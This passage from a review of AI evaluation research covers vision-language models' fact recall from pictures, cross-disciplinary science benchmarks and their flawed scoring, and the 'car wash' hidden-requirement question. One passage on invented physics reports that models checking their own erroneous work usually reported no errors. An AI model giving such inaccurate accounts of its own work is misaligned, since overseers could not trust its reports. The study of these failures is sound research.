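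Models sometimes misidentified subjects whose appearance they had learned. Min and colleagues selected pictures that a model identified in some of eight tries but not all, and inserted a sentence into its reasoning just before it went wrong. Accuracy rose by 13.3 points when the sentence mentioned an identifying detail, such as Saint Peter's keys in a painting, but by only 2.1 points when it described the picture in general terms. They then trained two small Qwen3.5 models with a reward for mentioning such details. The gains were modest, about two points on both recognition and factual questions, but recognition became more consistent. The larger model identified 794 of 2,264 pictures on all eight tries, up from 693.

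*Beyond Entity Recognition* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit from names in a harder test of 21 models, including GPT-5.4. The pictures often show several people or things, and the question picks one out by its appearance or asks which of them fits a fact. Without outside sources, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 57.1%. Supplying the names improved the models' accuracy on these questions by about 39%. This improvement doesn't show which step had failed, because a name helps both a model that did not recognise the subject and one that recognised it but could not use the result. The same limitation applies to *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a test of geographical reasoning. Its best score was 61.6 when the question named the place and 54.6 when a picture replaced the name.

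Pictures of text make it easier to separate the steps, because a model's transcript shows whether it has recognised the text. Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, showed models pictures of passages that contained the answer to a question, and counted only the passages from which a model had transcribed the answer correctly. Six VLMs that answered without reasoning still scored 7 to 14 points lower when given the picture than when given their own transcript. Among Qwen3-VL models, the gap was no smaller at 32 billion parameters than at 2 billion. On a smaller set of questions, the gap was 3.6 points for GPT-6.1 and absent for Gemini 4.

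No stored fact is involved here, but the cause looks related. In Qwen3-VL-8B, 81% of the information the answer drew from the picture had been transferred before the network had turned the letters into recognisable words. Models that reason before answering mostly avoid the problem because they quote the passage in their reasoning. When Shi deleted every mention of the answer from that reasoning, the benefit disappeared.

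Training can also nearly eliminate the gap between typed questions and questions shown as pictures. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) did this with a short round of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own answers. Adjusting only the language model brought accuracy on pictured questions to 92.7%, as high as adjusting the vision encoder as well, while adjusting the encoder alone reached 85.3%. At least for pictures of text, the main weakness was in how the language model used the encoder's output.

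### Whether facts learned from pictures can be used in text

In the test by Ma and colleagues, supplying the subject's name improved accuracy by only about 1% on questions about what the subject looks like in a different photograph, such as what a person wore at a particular event. A name apparently helps a model recall facts that people write down, but helps much less with facts that appear only in pictures.

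Using invented people lets researchers control whether a fact appears in pictures or in text. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, taught Gemma-3-4B to name 100 fictional people from either photographs or written descriptions, then tested it with the other. Knowledge carried over in both directions, but the model did clearly worse in the format it had not learned the names from. The drop was smaller from pictures to text than from text to pictures. Larger Gemma models learned more of the names, but the share that carried over hardly changed. Adding captioned pictures of similar fictional people reduced the drop, while adding ordinary captioned photographs did not.

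General knowledge seems to pass from text to pictures more easily than facts about individuals. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026), the researchers trained only the connection between the language model and the vision encoder, leaving both unchanged. They withheld every example that named the broader category of a pictured object, such as "bird" for a robin. The VLMs could still name the category, which the language model must have learned from text alone.

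The loss is far greater in unified models, which produce pictures as well as text. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, separately, to describe them. The drawings failed about 6% of the requirements on a checklist, and the descriptions failed 45%. For example, the model described Harry as holding a wand in the poster for the second Harry Potter film, but he holds a sword in the real one.

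The researchers then trained two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, to draw 600 fictional people by name. The portraits mostly had the right hair, eyes and accessories, but the models did little better than guessing when asked about these features in words. Aerni and colleagues compare this to the reversal curse. Web pages often show a film's title next to its poster but seldom next to a full description of the poster, so a model is trained mainly to draw the poster and not to describe it.

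Facts also transfer poorly in the other direction, from text to pictures. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) changed facts in unified models by altering how they complete sentences. The new facts appeared in generated pictures only an eighth to a quarter as often as in text.

Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, looked for ways to make such knowledge available in words. They trained three unified models to draw invented things, such as the number 10 shirt of a player called Arvenbrock, without ever mentioning the number in text. One model, SenseNova-U1, drew the right number for 88% of players but stated it for none. Across seven kinds of fact, it drew 61% correctly but answered only 20% of questions correctly, when guessing would have scored 16%.

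Training on questions and answers about half of the invented things gave mixed results for the other half. Examples that combined a question, a drawing and an answer in one sequence worked better on average. GLM-Omni improved the most, from 15% to 27%. When Li and colleagues then let it draw the object before answering, it reached 41%, and its score on shirt numbers rose from 0% to 36%. Drawing the object helped this model in the same way that writing down the glacier's name helps a VLM, because the model could then read what it had produced.

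## Scientific questions that span several disciplines

A question about a drug may require chemistry to work out how a molecule reacts and biology to work out how the reaction affects a cell. Like a two-hop question, it requires a model to combine pieces of knowledge that are usually taught separately, but the pieces can be methods of calculation or ways of reading data as well as single facts. Several tests from 2026 compare such questions with single-field questions. Models mostly score lower when more fields are involved, but the reason is hard to establish because cross-field questions also differ from single-field ones in other ways.

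### Sessions that combine up to four fields

Gong and colleagues built their test from 14,823 existing questions in 20 fields, which include art, music and sport as well as the sciences. They grouped fields whose questions were similar in meaning, which gave 24 combinations of two fields, 10 of three and 8 of four. A language model took one question from each field in a combination and used them to write a new question. It then wrote follow-up questions on the same topic, for an average of about six questions per session.

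Each question had a target difficulty and a target mix of fields, such as 55% mathematics and 45% physics. Three models checked whether the question met these targets, and the program generated a new one if it did not. The test has 8,598 sessions. A tested model sees the earlier conversation along with each new question, so one mistake can lead to others.

The main score is recall, the share of words in a reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. A session counts as a success if recall averages at least 50% over its questions. On multiple-choice questions, the model gets full marks for the right letter and none for a wrong one. The table shows average percentage scores by number of fields. The six large models in the first two rows include GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

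| Measure | One field | Two fields | Three fields | Four fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session success, six large models | 38.7 | 28.1 | 26.7 | 27.1 |
| Recall, six large models | 28.8 | 25.8 | 22.5 | 18.2 |
| Recall, all models | 31.3 | 28.0 | 24.1 | 21.9 |
| Answers that other models judged correct, all models | 37.1 | 33.0 | 29.0 | 26.8 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy, all models | 31.8 | 25.9 | 20.7 | 15.2 |

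Session success drops from 38.7% to 27.1% as fields are added, which Gong and colleagues cite as evidence that performance falls faster and faster. But the second field accounts for 10.6 of those 11.6 points, and the fourth makes no difference. Recall declines fairly steadily, and neither measure collapses at higher numbers of fields. In the large models, recall does fall slightly faster with each added field, by 3.0, 3.3 and 4.3 points, but across all models the last drop is the smallest.

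The single-field scores are a bigger problem because they show that the test measures something other than scientific ability. Many of the original questions come from public tests of general knowledge and school science, yet GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 42.5% of single-field sessions. Mixtral-8x7B, a much older and weaker model, succeeded in 74.6%. Gemma 2 2B, which is small enough to run on a phone, had a recall of 27.3%, close to GPT-5.2's 30.8%.

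Answer length probably explains part of this. Recall counts matching words and ignores extra ones, so a long answer has more chances to score. Mixtral's recall was 56.4% on single fields, but its F1 score, which also penalises extra words, was only 22.4%. The instructions told models to give only a short phrase or a final answer, without reasoning, so a model that followed them strictly was at a disadvantage if the reference answer was longer or worded differently.

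Word matching cannot explain the whole decline, because answers also got worse when other models judged their meaning. Guessing on the four-option multiple-choice questions would give 25%, so difficulty alone should not push scores down to 15.2%. Unreadable replies, tempting wrong options or wrong answer keys must account for some of the errors. Three models supplied the keys by majority vote. Six doctoral students checked half of the material and found problems in only 0.4% of it, which is hard to reconcile with scores below guessing.

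Gong and colleagues' most useful comparison uses only the first question of each session, before mistakes can build up. It compares recall on each composed question with average recall on the single-field questions it was made from. Recall was 3.3 points lower with two fields, 5.9 with three and 5.1 with four, so here too the decline did not accelerate as fields were added. Some combinations raised recall. For example, it was 48.6% on questions combining biology and medicine, compared with an average of 34.1% on the single-field questions.

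These drops are surprisingly small. If a composed question required two correct answers, and a model got each right about 20% of the time independently, it should get both right about 4% of the time. Average recall on the two-field questions was 16.3%. Recall gives credit for partly correct answers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models could often answer a composed question without knowing everything that the original questions tested. If so, many of the cross-field questions may not have tested integration.

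### Laboratory data and research tasks

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more demanding test of 1,116 questions written by researchers in chemistry, biology and materials science. Each question includes experimental evidence, such as a spectrum, a microscope image or an X-ray diffraction pattern. At least two experts checked each question, and the team removed or revised any that could be answered from the text alone.

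Of the 28 models tested, several of which used extended reasoning, Gemini 4 Argon did best, at 54.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 53.7%. On average, the models correctly answered 38.6% of the 602 single-discipline questions and 32.0% of the 514 questions that span two or three disciplines. With this many questions in each group, the 6.6-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The experts also labelled each question with the sub-fields it draws on, such as genetics or polymer chemistry. Average accuracy was 39.5% with one label, 39.3% with two, 32.7% with three and 30.5% with four. Accuracy was almost the same with two sub-fields as with one, whereas in the sessions of Gong and colleagues nearly all of the fall in success came with the second field. The two tests define fields differently, but together they don't point to a particular number of fields at which models begin to fail.

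The content of the questions could account for much of the gap between single-discipline and cross-discipline accuracy. Accuracy varied far more between sub-fields, from 27.8% in organic and polymer materials to 41.6% in organic chemistry. If the cross-discipline questions drew more heavily on difficult sub-fields, models would score lower on them even if they had no trouble combining fields. Han and colleagues caution that the number of labels does not isolate difficulty or establish a cause.

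Their analysis of wrong answers also suggests that integration is not the main problem. The most common cause was imprecise reading of a figure, at 33.4% of a typical model's errors. In another 21.5%, the model relied on prior knowledge of similar cases instead of the figure. Failure to combine observations into one consistent conclusion was a separate, smaller category.

Some errors came from missing knowledge. Eleven of the models were also tested with web search, and ten of those could run code as well. All 11 scored at least slightly higher with these tools, but the best score was only 56.1%. Of the 706 corrections that the researchers could trace to a particular use of the tools, 48.2% came from looking up a fact and 37.3% from analysing the image with code. The tools also led to 247 new errors, nearly half of them because the model combined the new information badly with the original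 evidence.

Training on scientific material does not guarantee better results. Four models specialised for science averaged 25.0%, while the 24 general models averaged 37.3%. The models in the two groups also differ in size and release date, so the comparison does not show that specialisation lowers scores.

Research tasks that take hours show a similar but weaker pattern. *NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) turned 90 papers from Nature journals into programming tasks. A coding agent, a language model that can write and run programs, receives the data and the problem but not the published method. It has four hours to match the paper's best result. On average, ten agents matched it on 33.1% of the 75 single-discipline tasks and 28.0% of the 15 cross-discipline tasks.

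There were only 15 cross-discipline tasks, so that difference amounts to less than one task per agent. Eight of the ten agents did worse on these tasks, but all ten worked on the same 15, so a few hard ones could have lowered most of their scores. The differences between subjects were again much larger: scores ranged from 17.9% in biomedical modelling to 60.0% in relational reasoning.

Wang and colleagues attribute only 3.1% of the agents' failures to misunderstanding the task, compared with 45.1% to a poor choice of method and 24.4% to running out of time or computing power. The agents tended to turn each problem into a standard exercise in predicting labels from data. This approach accounted for 45.5% of their successes, but it let them match a paper's result without combining the ideas behind it.

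### Paired problems with the same reasoning

Researchers can separate knowledge from reasoning by keeping the reasoning the same and changing the field. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) made 144 pairs of problems this way in *ISOSCI*. In one pair, the physics problem is to find the pressure of a gas, given its amount, temperature and volume. The chemistry problem is to find the acidity of a solution, given the concentration and strength of an acid. In both, the solver must recall a formula, insert the numbers and calculate, but the formulas are unrelated.

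Each problem in this test belongs to one field. "Cross-domain" refers to the pairs, which match problems from two different fields (physics, chemistry, biology or earth science). If a model solves the gas problem but fails the acid problem, this suggests that it lacks the chemistry knowledge, because both problems require the same kind of reasoning.

Abdaljalil and colleagues used the pairs to study what extended reasoning improves. They made five comparisons, either between a reasoning model and a standard one or between the same model with its reasoning mode on and off. They counted a gain when the reasoning version solved a problem that the standard version had failed. Across the five comparisons, they counted 69 pairs with at least one gain, and 63 of these (91.3%) had a gain on only one of the two problems. They argue that better reasoning should have helped with both, and conclude that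 the reasoning mode mainly helps models retrieve knowledge.

Chance would produce almost the same result because gains were rare, between 8 and 22 among the 288 problems in each comparison. If gains had fallen on problems at random, about 97% of the affected pairs would have had a gain on only one member. The observed figure was 91.3%, so gains occurred together slightly more often than chance predicts. A gain on both members also requires the standard version to have failed both, and one standard model, GPT-4o-mini, had already solved 61.5% of the problems.

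Many of the gains were probably random. Turning on the reasoning mode helped Qwen3-32B on 21 problems and hurt it on 20. It helped Gemini 2.0 Flash on 8 and hurt it on 9. The prompt also told every model to think step by step, so even the standard versions reasoned in writing. The test therefore compared two amounts of written reasoning, on problems that need only three to five steps.

Matching problems across fields is still a sound idea, because it could show how often a model can carry out a procedure in one field but not in another. That is a more direct question than where the model's gains fall. Gemini 2.0 Flash, with its reasoning mode off, solved 65.3% of the problems in physics, 59.4% in chemistry, 58.3% in biology and 65.3% in earth science. With about 70 problems per field, differences of this size could be due to chance, so there is little sign that this model's knowledge was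 much weaker in one field than in another.

### Errors in the questions

Matched problems are a reliable test only if their answer keys are correct. In an example pair from Abdaljalil and colleagues, both problems require finding the probability that a sample's average falls within a certain range. The first problem concerns people's oxygen intake, and its correct answer is 0.6247. The second concerns the concentration of salt solutions and has different numbers, but the answer in its key is also 0.6247. The correct answer is about 0.878, so a model that calculates it correctly is marked wrong.

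With an error like this, a reasoning model that solves both problems gets credit for only one, and the result looks like evidence that it lacked the knowledge for the other. The pair is also flawed because both problems depend on the same piece of statistics, although the design requires them to draw on different knowledge. Neither problem tests any physics or chemistry.

A second printed pair shows a subtler mismatch. In one problem, the solver is given the diameters of a pipe at two points and has to find how fast the liquid flows at one of them, which requires squaring the diameters to compare the areas. The matching problem, about a gas passing through a membrane, gives the areas directly, so it takes one less step of reasoning.

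The method of checking made such errors likely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the partner problems and then, along with two other models, rated each pair. The models scored whether the logic matched, the knowledge differed, the difficulty was similar and each problem was complete. They also noted whether the answer seemed correct, but this did not affect whether a pair was accepted.

Wang and colleagues found that many of their tasks still had faults after passing 36 automated checks. They gave two models the original papers and asked them to reproduce the published methods. When a model failed, the team examined whether the model or the task had caused the failure. They dropped 45 tasks for systematic faults at this stage and repaired 17 others. Of the about 160 tasks they had constructed, 90 remained.

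Wrong answer keys lower the scores of strong models the most. If 10% of the keys in a test are wrong, a model that solves every problem scores about 90%, while one that solves 30% scores about 27%, so the gap between them shrinks from 70 points to about 63. Faulty questions can also create a false gap between scores on single-field and cross-field questions, because a question that draws on four fields has more places for a mistake and fewer people are qualified to check all of it. None of these studies measured whether errors were more common in their cross-field questions.

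### Invented laws of physics

Invented science, like the invented people in the two-hop experiments, keeps the answers out of the training data. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) described three worlds to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration, so an object moves only while something pushes it. Another follows Aristotle's physics. The third, Decay World, has invented laws in four areas of physics.

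A model first reads 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and infers the rules behind them. In a fresh session, it puts those rules into a precise form. It then uses them to predict outcomes in new situations, and finally it looks for errors in its own work. Each later session starts with only the text the model produced earlier, and no person corrects it. Two language models judge the results, and people settle cases where the judges disagree strongly. To pass, a model must succeed in the first three stages.

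The models passed 6 of 15 trials in the world with the altered force law, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's world and none of 15 in Decay World. In Decay World they nearly always predicted the right direction of change, such as whether a quantity would grow or shrink. They often got the size of the change wrong because they calculated it with the relations of real physics instead of Decay World's laws.

Four areas offer more opportunities for ordinary mistakes than one, which could explain the result in Decay World even if combining the areas added no difficulty. If a model had a 40% chance of getting each area right, as in the world with one altered law, and these chances were independent, it would get all four right only about 3% of the time. Zero passes in 15 trials would then be the most likely result. This estimate is rough because trials in the other two worlds also had to meet a structural criterion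 that Zhang did not apply to Decay World.

Fifteen trials are also very few, since a model with a true pass rate of 15% would fail all of them about 9% of the time. The errors are more informative than the pass rate because they show models replacing a rule they had worked out for themselves with a familiar one. In at least two thirds of the trials that contained an earlier error, the models reviewed their own work and reported none.

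### Harder questions or more relations at once

Models may score lower on cross-field questions simply because these questions require more knowledge. Suppose a model can recall 90% of the relevant facts in every field. It will recall both facts needed for a two-field question about 81% of the time, so its scores will fall with each added field even if it makes no mistakes in combining the facts it recalls. To rule this out, researchers would have to keep only the questions for which the model can recall each required fact, as they do with two-hop questions. They did not do this in any of the tests described here.

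Questions that span more fields may also be harder in general. Gong and colleagues rated the difficulty of every question on a scale from 0 to 1, partly from the performance of three models. The average for opening questions rose from 0.39 with one field to 0.49, 0.54 and 0.55 with two, three and four. Because difficulty rose with the number of fields, either could explain the lower scores.

A more specific explanation is that cross-field questions make a model consider more relations at once. Psychologists define a problem's relational complexity as the number of interacting quantities that someone has to consider together. Choosing a material for a machine part, for example, may involve the material's chemistry, physical properties and cost. If the chemistry rules out all but one material, the solver can check the other two requirements one at a time. If every change in composition affects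 both strength and cost, the solver has to weigh all three together. Both problems span the same fields, but the second has higher relational complexity.

Unlike the other explanations, this one predicts that a problem within one field will be just as hard as a cross-field problem with as many interacting quantities. It also predicts that a cross-field problem that can be solved in separate steps will cause little extra trouble, especially for a model that can write down each intermediate result.

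Existing results give only weak support to the idea that the number of relations matters more than crossing a boundary between fields. In the test by Han and colleagues, accuracy was the same with one sub-field as with two and fell with three, as the idea predicts, but questions with three labels may simply be harder. The scores that Gong and colleagues report for different types of question are evidence against the idea. If relations are the problem, reasoning questions should suffer most, yet recall on them fell only from 37.5% with one field to 32.9% with four. Recall fell from 24.5% to 17.7% on questions of fact, and by more than half on multiple-choice questions. Because the scoring is so unreliable, these results cast doubt on the idea but don't refute it.

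A better test would vary the number of fields and the number of interacting quantities separately. Researchers could write one version of a problem that uses only quantities from physics and another with the same structure that uses quantities from physics, chemistry and biology. They could then add or remove a relation between quantities in both versions. If models scored lower on the three-field version even when they knew every fact involved, combining fields would itself be a source of difficulty.

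## The car wash question

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user named Kévin asked four chat assistants for advice about washing a car: "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The post spread quickly. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that it drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

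Unlike the scientific questions, this one requires no specialist knowledge. Answering it correctly only takes recognizing that an unstated requirement matters more than the short distance. The question closely resembles many ordinary questions in which a short distance is a good reason to walk, but unlike the riddles with the trick removed, it is not an altered version of a famous puzzle.

### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

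In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that provides access to many models through one service. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and explain its choice. On the first try, 11 chose to drive. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five were right every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4), 15 were right some of the time and 33 were never right.

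The models' average barely changed when the test was repeated, although Wunderlich describes the repeated result as worse. They were right on 106 of the 530 repeated tries, or 20%, compared with 21% on the single try. The number of models that passed fell from 11 to five because a model now had to be right all ten times. A single try was a poor guide to how an individual model would do on repeated tries. Perplexity's Sonar was right the first time and wrong on all ten later tries, while GLM-4.7 was wrong at first and then right six times out of ten.

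Some right answers were not based on the need to have the car at the car wash. Sonar chose driving because, it argued, walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. It repeated this argument in the later runs but concluded each time that walking was better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic wash might require driving the car into it, but still chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car would still be at home.

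The company Rapidata put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose to drive. Wunderlich writes that this beats 48 of the 53 models, but by the published scores it beats 46, because the other seven were right at least eight times out of ten. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, about as often as people.

The human figure can be compared with the models' average of 20%, since each person answered once. It is unclear why 28.5% of people chose walking. Careless answers are unlikely to explain all of it, because 57% of participants would have had to pick at random if everyone who paid attention chose to drive.

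Some social media users blamed the question for being unclear. In IBM Think's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM scientist Chris Hay explains the failures differently, saying that most of the models that fail are small or have extended reasoning switched off. Wunderlich's results support this only in part. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, was right only twice, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, was right every time.

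Hay's colleague Marina Danilevsky says that models now get the question right because they have learned it from Reddit. That may be true of some models, but in Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, an undated poll of 35 models that includes the later GPT-5.4 Mini, 22 still chose walking and 12 chose driving. Because the question is now so famous, a right answer is weak evidence that a model can handle others like it.

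### How distance and the need for the car combine

A model may answer "drive" because it has recognised that the car must be there, or because it favours driving in general. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities by changing the reason for the trip. If the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, the car is no longer needed and walking is the better answer. A model that simply favours driving still answers "drive".

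They began with seven models that they could run themselves, five from the Qwen family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. After each question they added the word "Final:" and measured the probability of WALK and of DRIVE as the next word. Their score is the logarithm of the probability of WALK divided by the probability of DRIVE, so it is positive when WALK is more likely and negative when DRIVE is. Each extra point multiplies the odds of WALK over DRIVE by about 2.7.

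Li and colleagues then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. For Qwen3-32B, the results look like this on a graph with distance along the bottom and the score up the side:

- The coffee shop curve starts at +8.4 at 10 metres, slopes downwards as the distance grows, and is first below zero at 5 kilometres.
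- The car wash curve starts at +4.9 and slopes downwards in a similar way, but is already below zero at 2 kilometres. On average it lies 2.9 points below the coffee shop curve.

At 10 metres from the car wash, the model still gave "walk" about 130 times the probability of "drive". If it had treated the car as a requirement, the car wash curve would have been flat and below zero, because the car has to be there at any distance. Instead, it treated the need for the car as one more reason to drive, which a short enough distance could outweigh. None of the seven models had a flat curve. The six that recommended walking at 100 metres switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

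The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, but its curve also sloped downwards. It only weakly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away (+0.9), so a small shift towards driving was enough to produce the right answer. It would have seemed to understand the requirement if it had been tested only on the original question.

Li and colleagues describe the shift as roughly constant, which is only approximately true. In Qwen3-8B it was 8.8 points at 10 metres but 4.9 on average, so the need for the car mattered more at short distances. Their main measure of similarity, the correlation between the two curves, would not reveal this flattening, because a curve with half the slope can still correlate perfectly with the original. The finding that no model treats the car as a strict requirement is based on where the curves start and cross zero,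 not on the correlation.

The experiment also applies only to models that must answer immediately. For GPT-OSS-120B, the probabilities of the two words favoured driving with all six wordings of the question used by Li and colleagues. But when the model wrote full replies in Wunderlich's test, it chose to drive in only one of ten tries.

### Paired scoring

To test models whose output probabilities are unavailable, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 matched pairs of scenarios. In one version of each scenario an unstated requirement applies, and in the other a small edit removes it. For example, the edit may replace a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. The researchers accepted a scenario only if at least four of five people agreed on the best action in each version. They dropped 41 candidates, including the car wash scenario from their earlier test.

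They call the action that satisfies the requirement, such as driving, the constraint-heavy action. Its probability is pA when the requirement applies and pR when the edit has removed it. Selectivity is the difference:

S = pA − pR

A model that always responds correctly to the edit has a selectivity of 1. A model that always recommends driving has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0, even though it gets every question right when the requirement applies. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the constraint-heavy action in 100% of cases when it was needed and in 18% when it wasn't, so its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. GPT-5.4's selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61.

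Li and colleagues tested ten models in July 2026 with their default reasoning settings, and the table shows six of them. The last column gives pA for the 16 scenarios of the car wash type, in which an object has to be at the destination.

| | pA | pR | Selectivity | pA where an object must be present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
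| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | – |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model with higher selectivity than the human raters, and the difference of 0.009 is too small to be meaningful. The human figure is also somewhat inflated, because the same people's ratings were used to choose the scenarios. Still, these trained raters chose the constraint-heavy action 96% of the time when it was needed. This suggests the 71.5% in the Rapidata test understates how well people do on such questions when they answer carefully.

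An ordinary test contains only questions where the requirement applies, and so measures only pA. A fairer accuracy score is the average of pA and 1 − pR, which gives both versions equal weight. The ordinary score exceeds this average by half the difference between the two error rates:

pA − ½(pA + 1 − pR) = ½(pR − (1 − pA))

Here pR is the rate at which a model applies a requirement that is absent, and 1 − pA is the rate at which it misses one that is present. For Claude Opus 4.6 the difference is ½(0.18 − 0) = 0.09, so its score falls from 100% on ordinary questions to 91% on pairs, and its rank falls from first to fourth. The ordinary score was too high for all ten models because each applied absent requirements more often than it missed real ones.

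Selectivity counts these two errors equally because it measures whether a model's choice depends on the requirement, not how much harm its mistakes do. Someone who drives when they could easily have carried a lamp still delivers it, but someone who walks to the car wash comes home with a dirty car. A model with low selectivity may therefore still give usable advice if most of its errors come from excessive caution.

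### Requirements that models miss most often

Before CORE-100, Li and colleagues had tested 14 models on the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts that models answer in their own words. Of these, 142 are questions with a hidden requirement, which can be one of five kinds. Models averaged 84.2% on these questions. They averaged 61.5% when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car wash question, and 81.7% to 93.3% on the other four kinds, such as questions about a service that the business doesn't offer.

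On questions like the car wash one, GPT-5.4 scored 60.6%, GPT-OSS-120B 31.7% and Llama 4 Scout 29.4%. CORE-100 showed the same pattern, with an average pA across its ten models of 73% when an object had to be present and at least 92% for every other kind of requirement. Models chose to drive only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% on the CORE-100 questions of this type, but 80.6% and 91.1% on those in HOB. The comparison is loose, because HOB uses different questions and a language model grades the answers. Still, choosing between two labelled options is probably easier than giving advice in their own words, and the models may be less reliable in conversation than their perfect scores suggest.

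Models also miss the requirement more often when the cue is strong. Li and colleagues wrote 19 HOB scenarios in three versions with cues of different strength, for example placing the car wash 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or two miles away. Average accuracy was 70.0% with the strongest cue, 76.1% with the middle one and 84.3% with the weakest. The models in this test wrote full answers, so distance also influences models that don't have to answer at once.

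HOB also contains versions with the requirement removed, but comparing the two versions doesn't reliably measure selectivity. They differ in length by about ten words on average, so something other than the requirement could change the answer. Grading can also be unreliable. In a separate check with CORE-100 answers, Li and colleagues gave a grading model the requirement each scenario was about, even when the edit had removed it. The grader marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the edited versions as wrong. When given only the question, the right answer and the response, it made no errors.

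### Whether models lack the knowledge

Models have evidently learned that a car must be at the car wash to be washed. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times, and it recommended walking every time. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected its answer 95% of the time. Jo acknowledges that this follow-up almost gives the answer away, but the model must already have learned the fact to use the hint.

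*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem on a larger scale. Its test, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests that cannot be carried out as described. In one, a worker has to move 300 kilograms of sand with an open funnel, and the user asks how many trips that will take. In another, someone wants to pay for supermarket shopping with amusement park tokens. The requests contain about six numbers on average, which can lead the model to start calculating.

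To pass, a model had to point out the problem early in its response and decline to carry out the task. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%. For each of the test's four types of impossible task, models did worse on requests that contained more numbers.

These scores do not show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept a request only if a model had failed it and rewrote requests that proved too easy. They selected the requests using Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are also among the 12 models they tested.

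The grading is also strict. In the supermarket example, a discount reduces the bill from 280 yuan to 250. A helpful reply might explain that the shop won't accept the tokens and then give the cash price, but it could fail under the grading rules because it continues the calculation.

DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity in CORE-100 but passed only 14.4% of SaliTrap. In another 33.2% of SaliTrap cases, it identified the problem but carried on anyway. One likely reason is that CORE-100 offers the right answer as one of two options, whereas SaliTrap requires the model to reject a request that the user presents as reasonable. The selection of difficult items for SaliTrap must also lower the model's score, so the two results don't contradict each other.

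Wu and colleagues then tested whether the models had the relevant knowledge. They took responses in which Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2 or DeepSeek R1 had recognised the problem but complied. They asked the same model directly whether the scenario was possible, leaving out the numbers and the task. The models answered correctly in 90.1% to 96.5% of cases.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The models had already shown in their first response that they knew about the problem, so the result doesn't apply to cases where a model never mentioned it. All the direct questions were also about impossible things, so a model inclined to answer "no" would have done well without knowing much.

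In another of their experiments, an added instruction told DeepSeek V4 Pro to check first whether the task was physically possible. The share of responses that raised no objection fell from 43.0% to 5.0%, so in most of these cases the model had the knowledge to object but did not use it unless prompted. Its pass rate rose less, from 13.4% to 42.5%, because it often objected and then carried on with the task. SaliTrap contains no feasible requests, so the experiment does not test whether the instruction would also make the model reject tasks that are possible.

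*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) looks for the same gap inside the network. It argues that a probe can detect from a model's internal signals that a requirement applies, even though the model's answer doesn't reflect it. For causal evidence, it uses activation patching. Copying in signals from a prompt that states the requirement restores the right answer, without changing answers to versions that lack the requirement. This would mean that the model encodes the requirement but doesn't pass it to the part of the process that chooses the answer.

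### Prompts that help and where they stop helping

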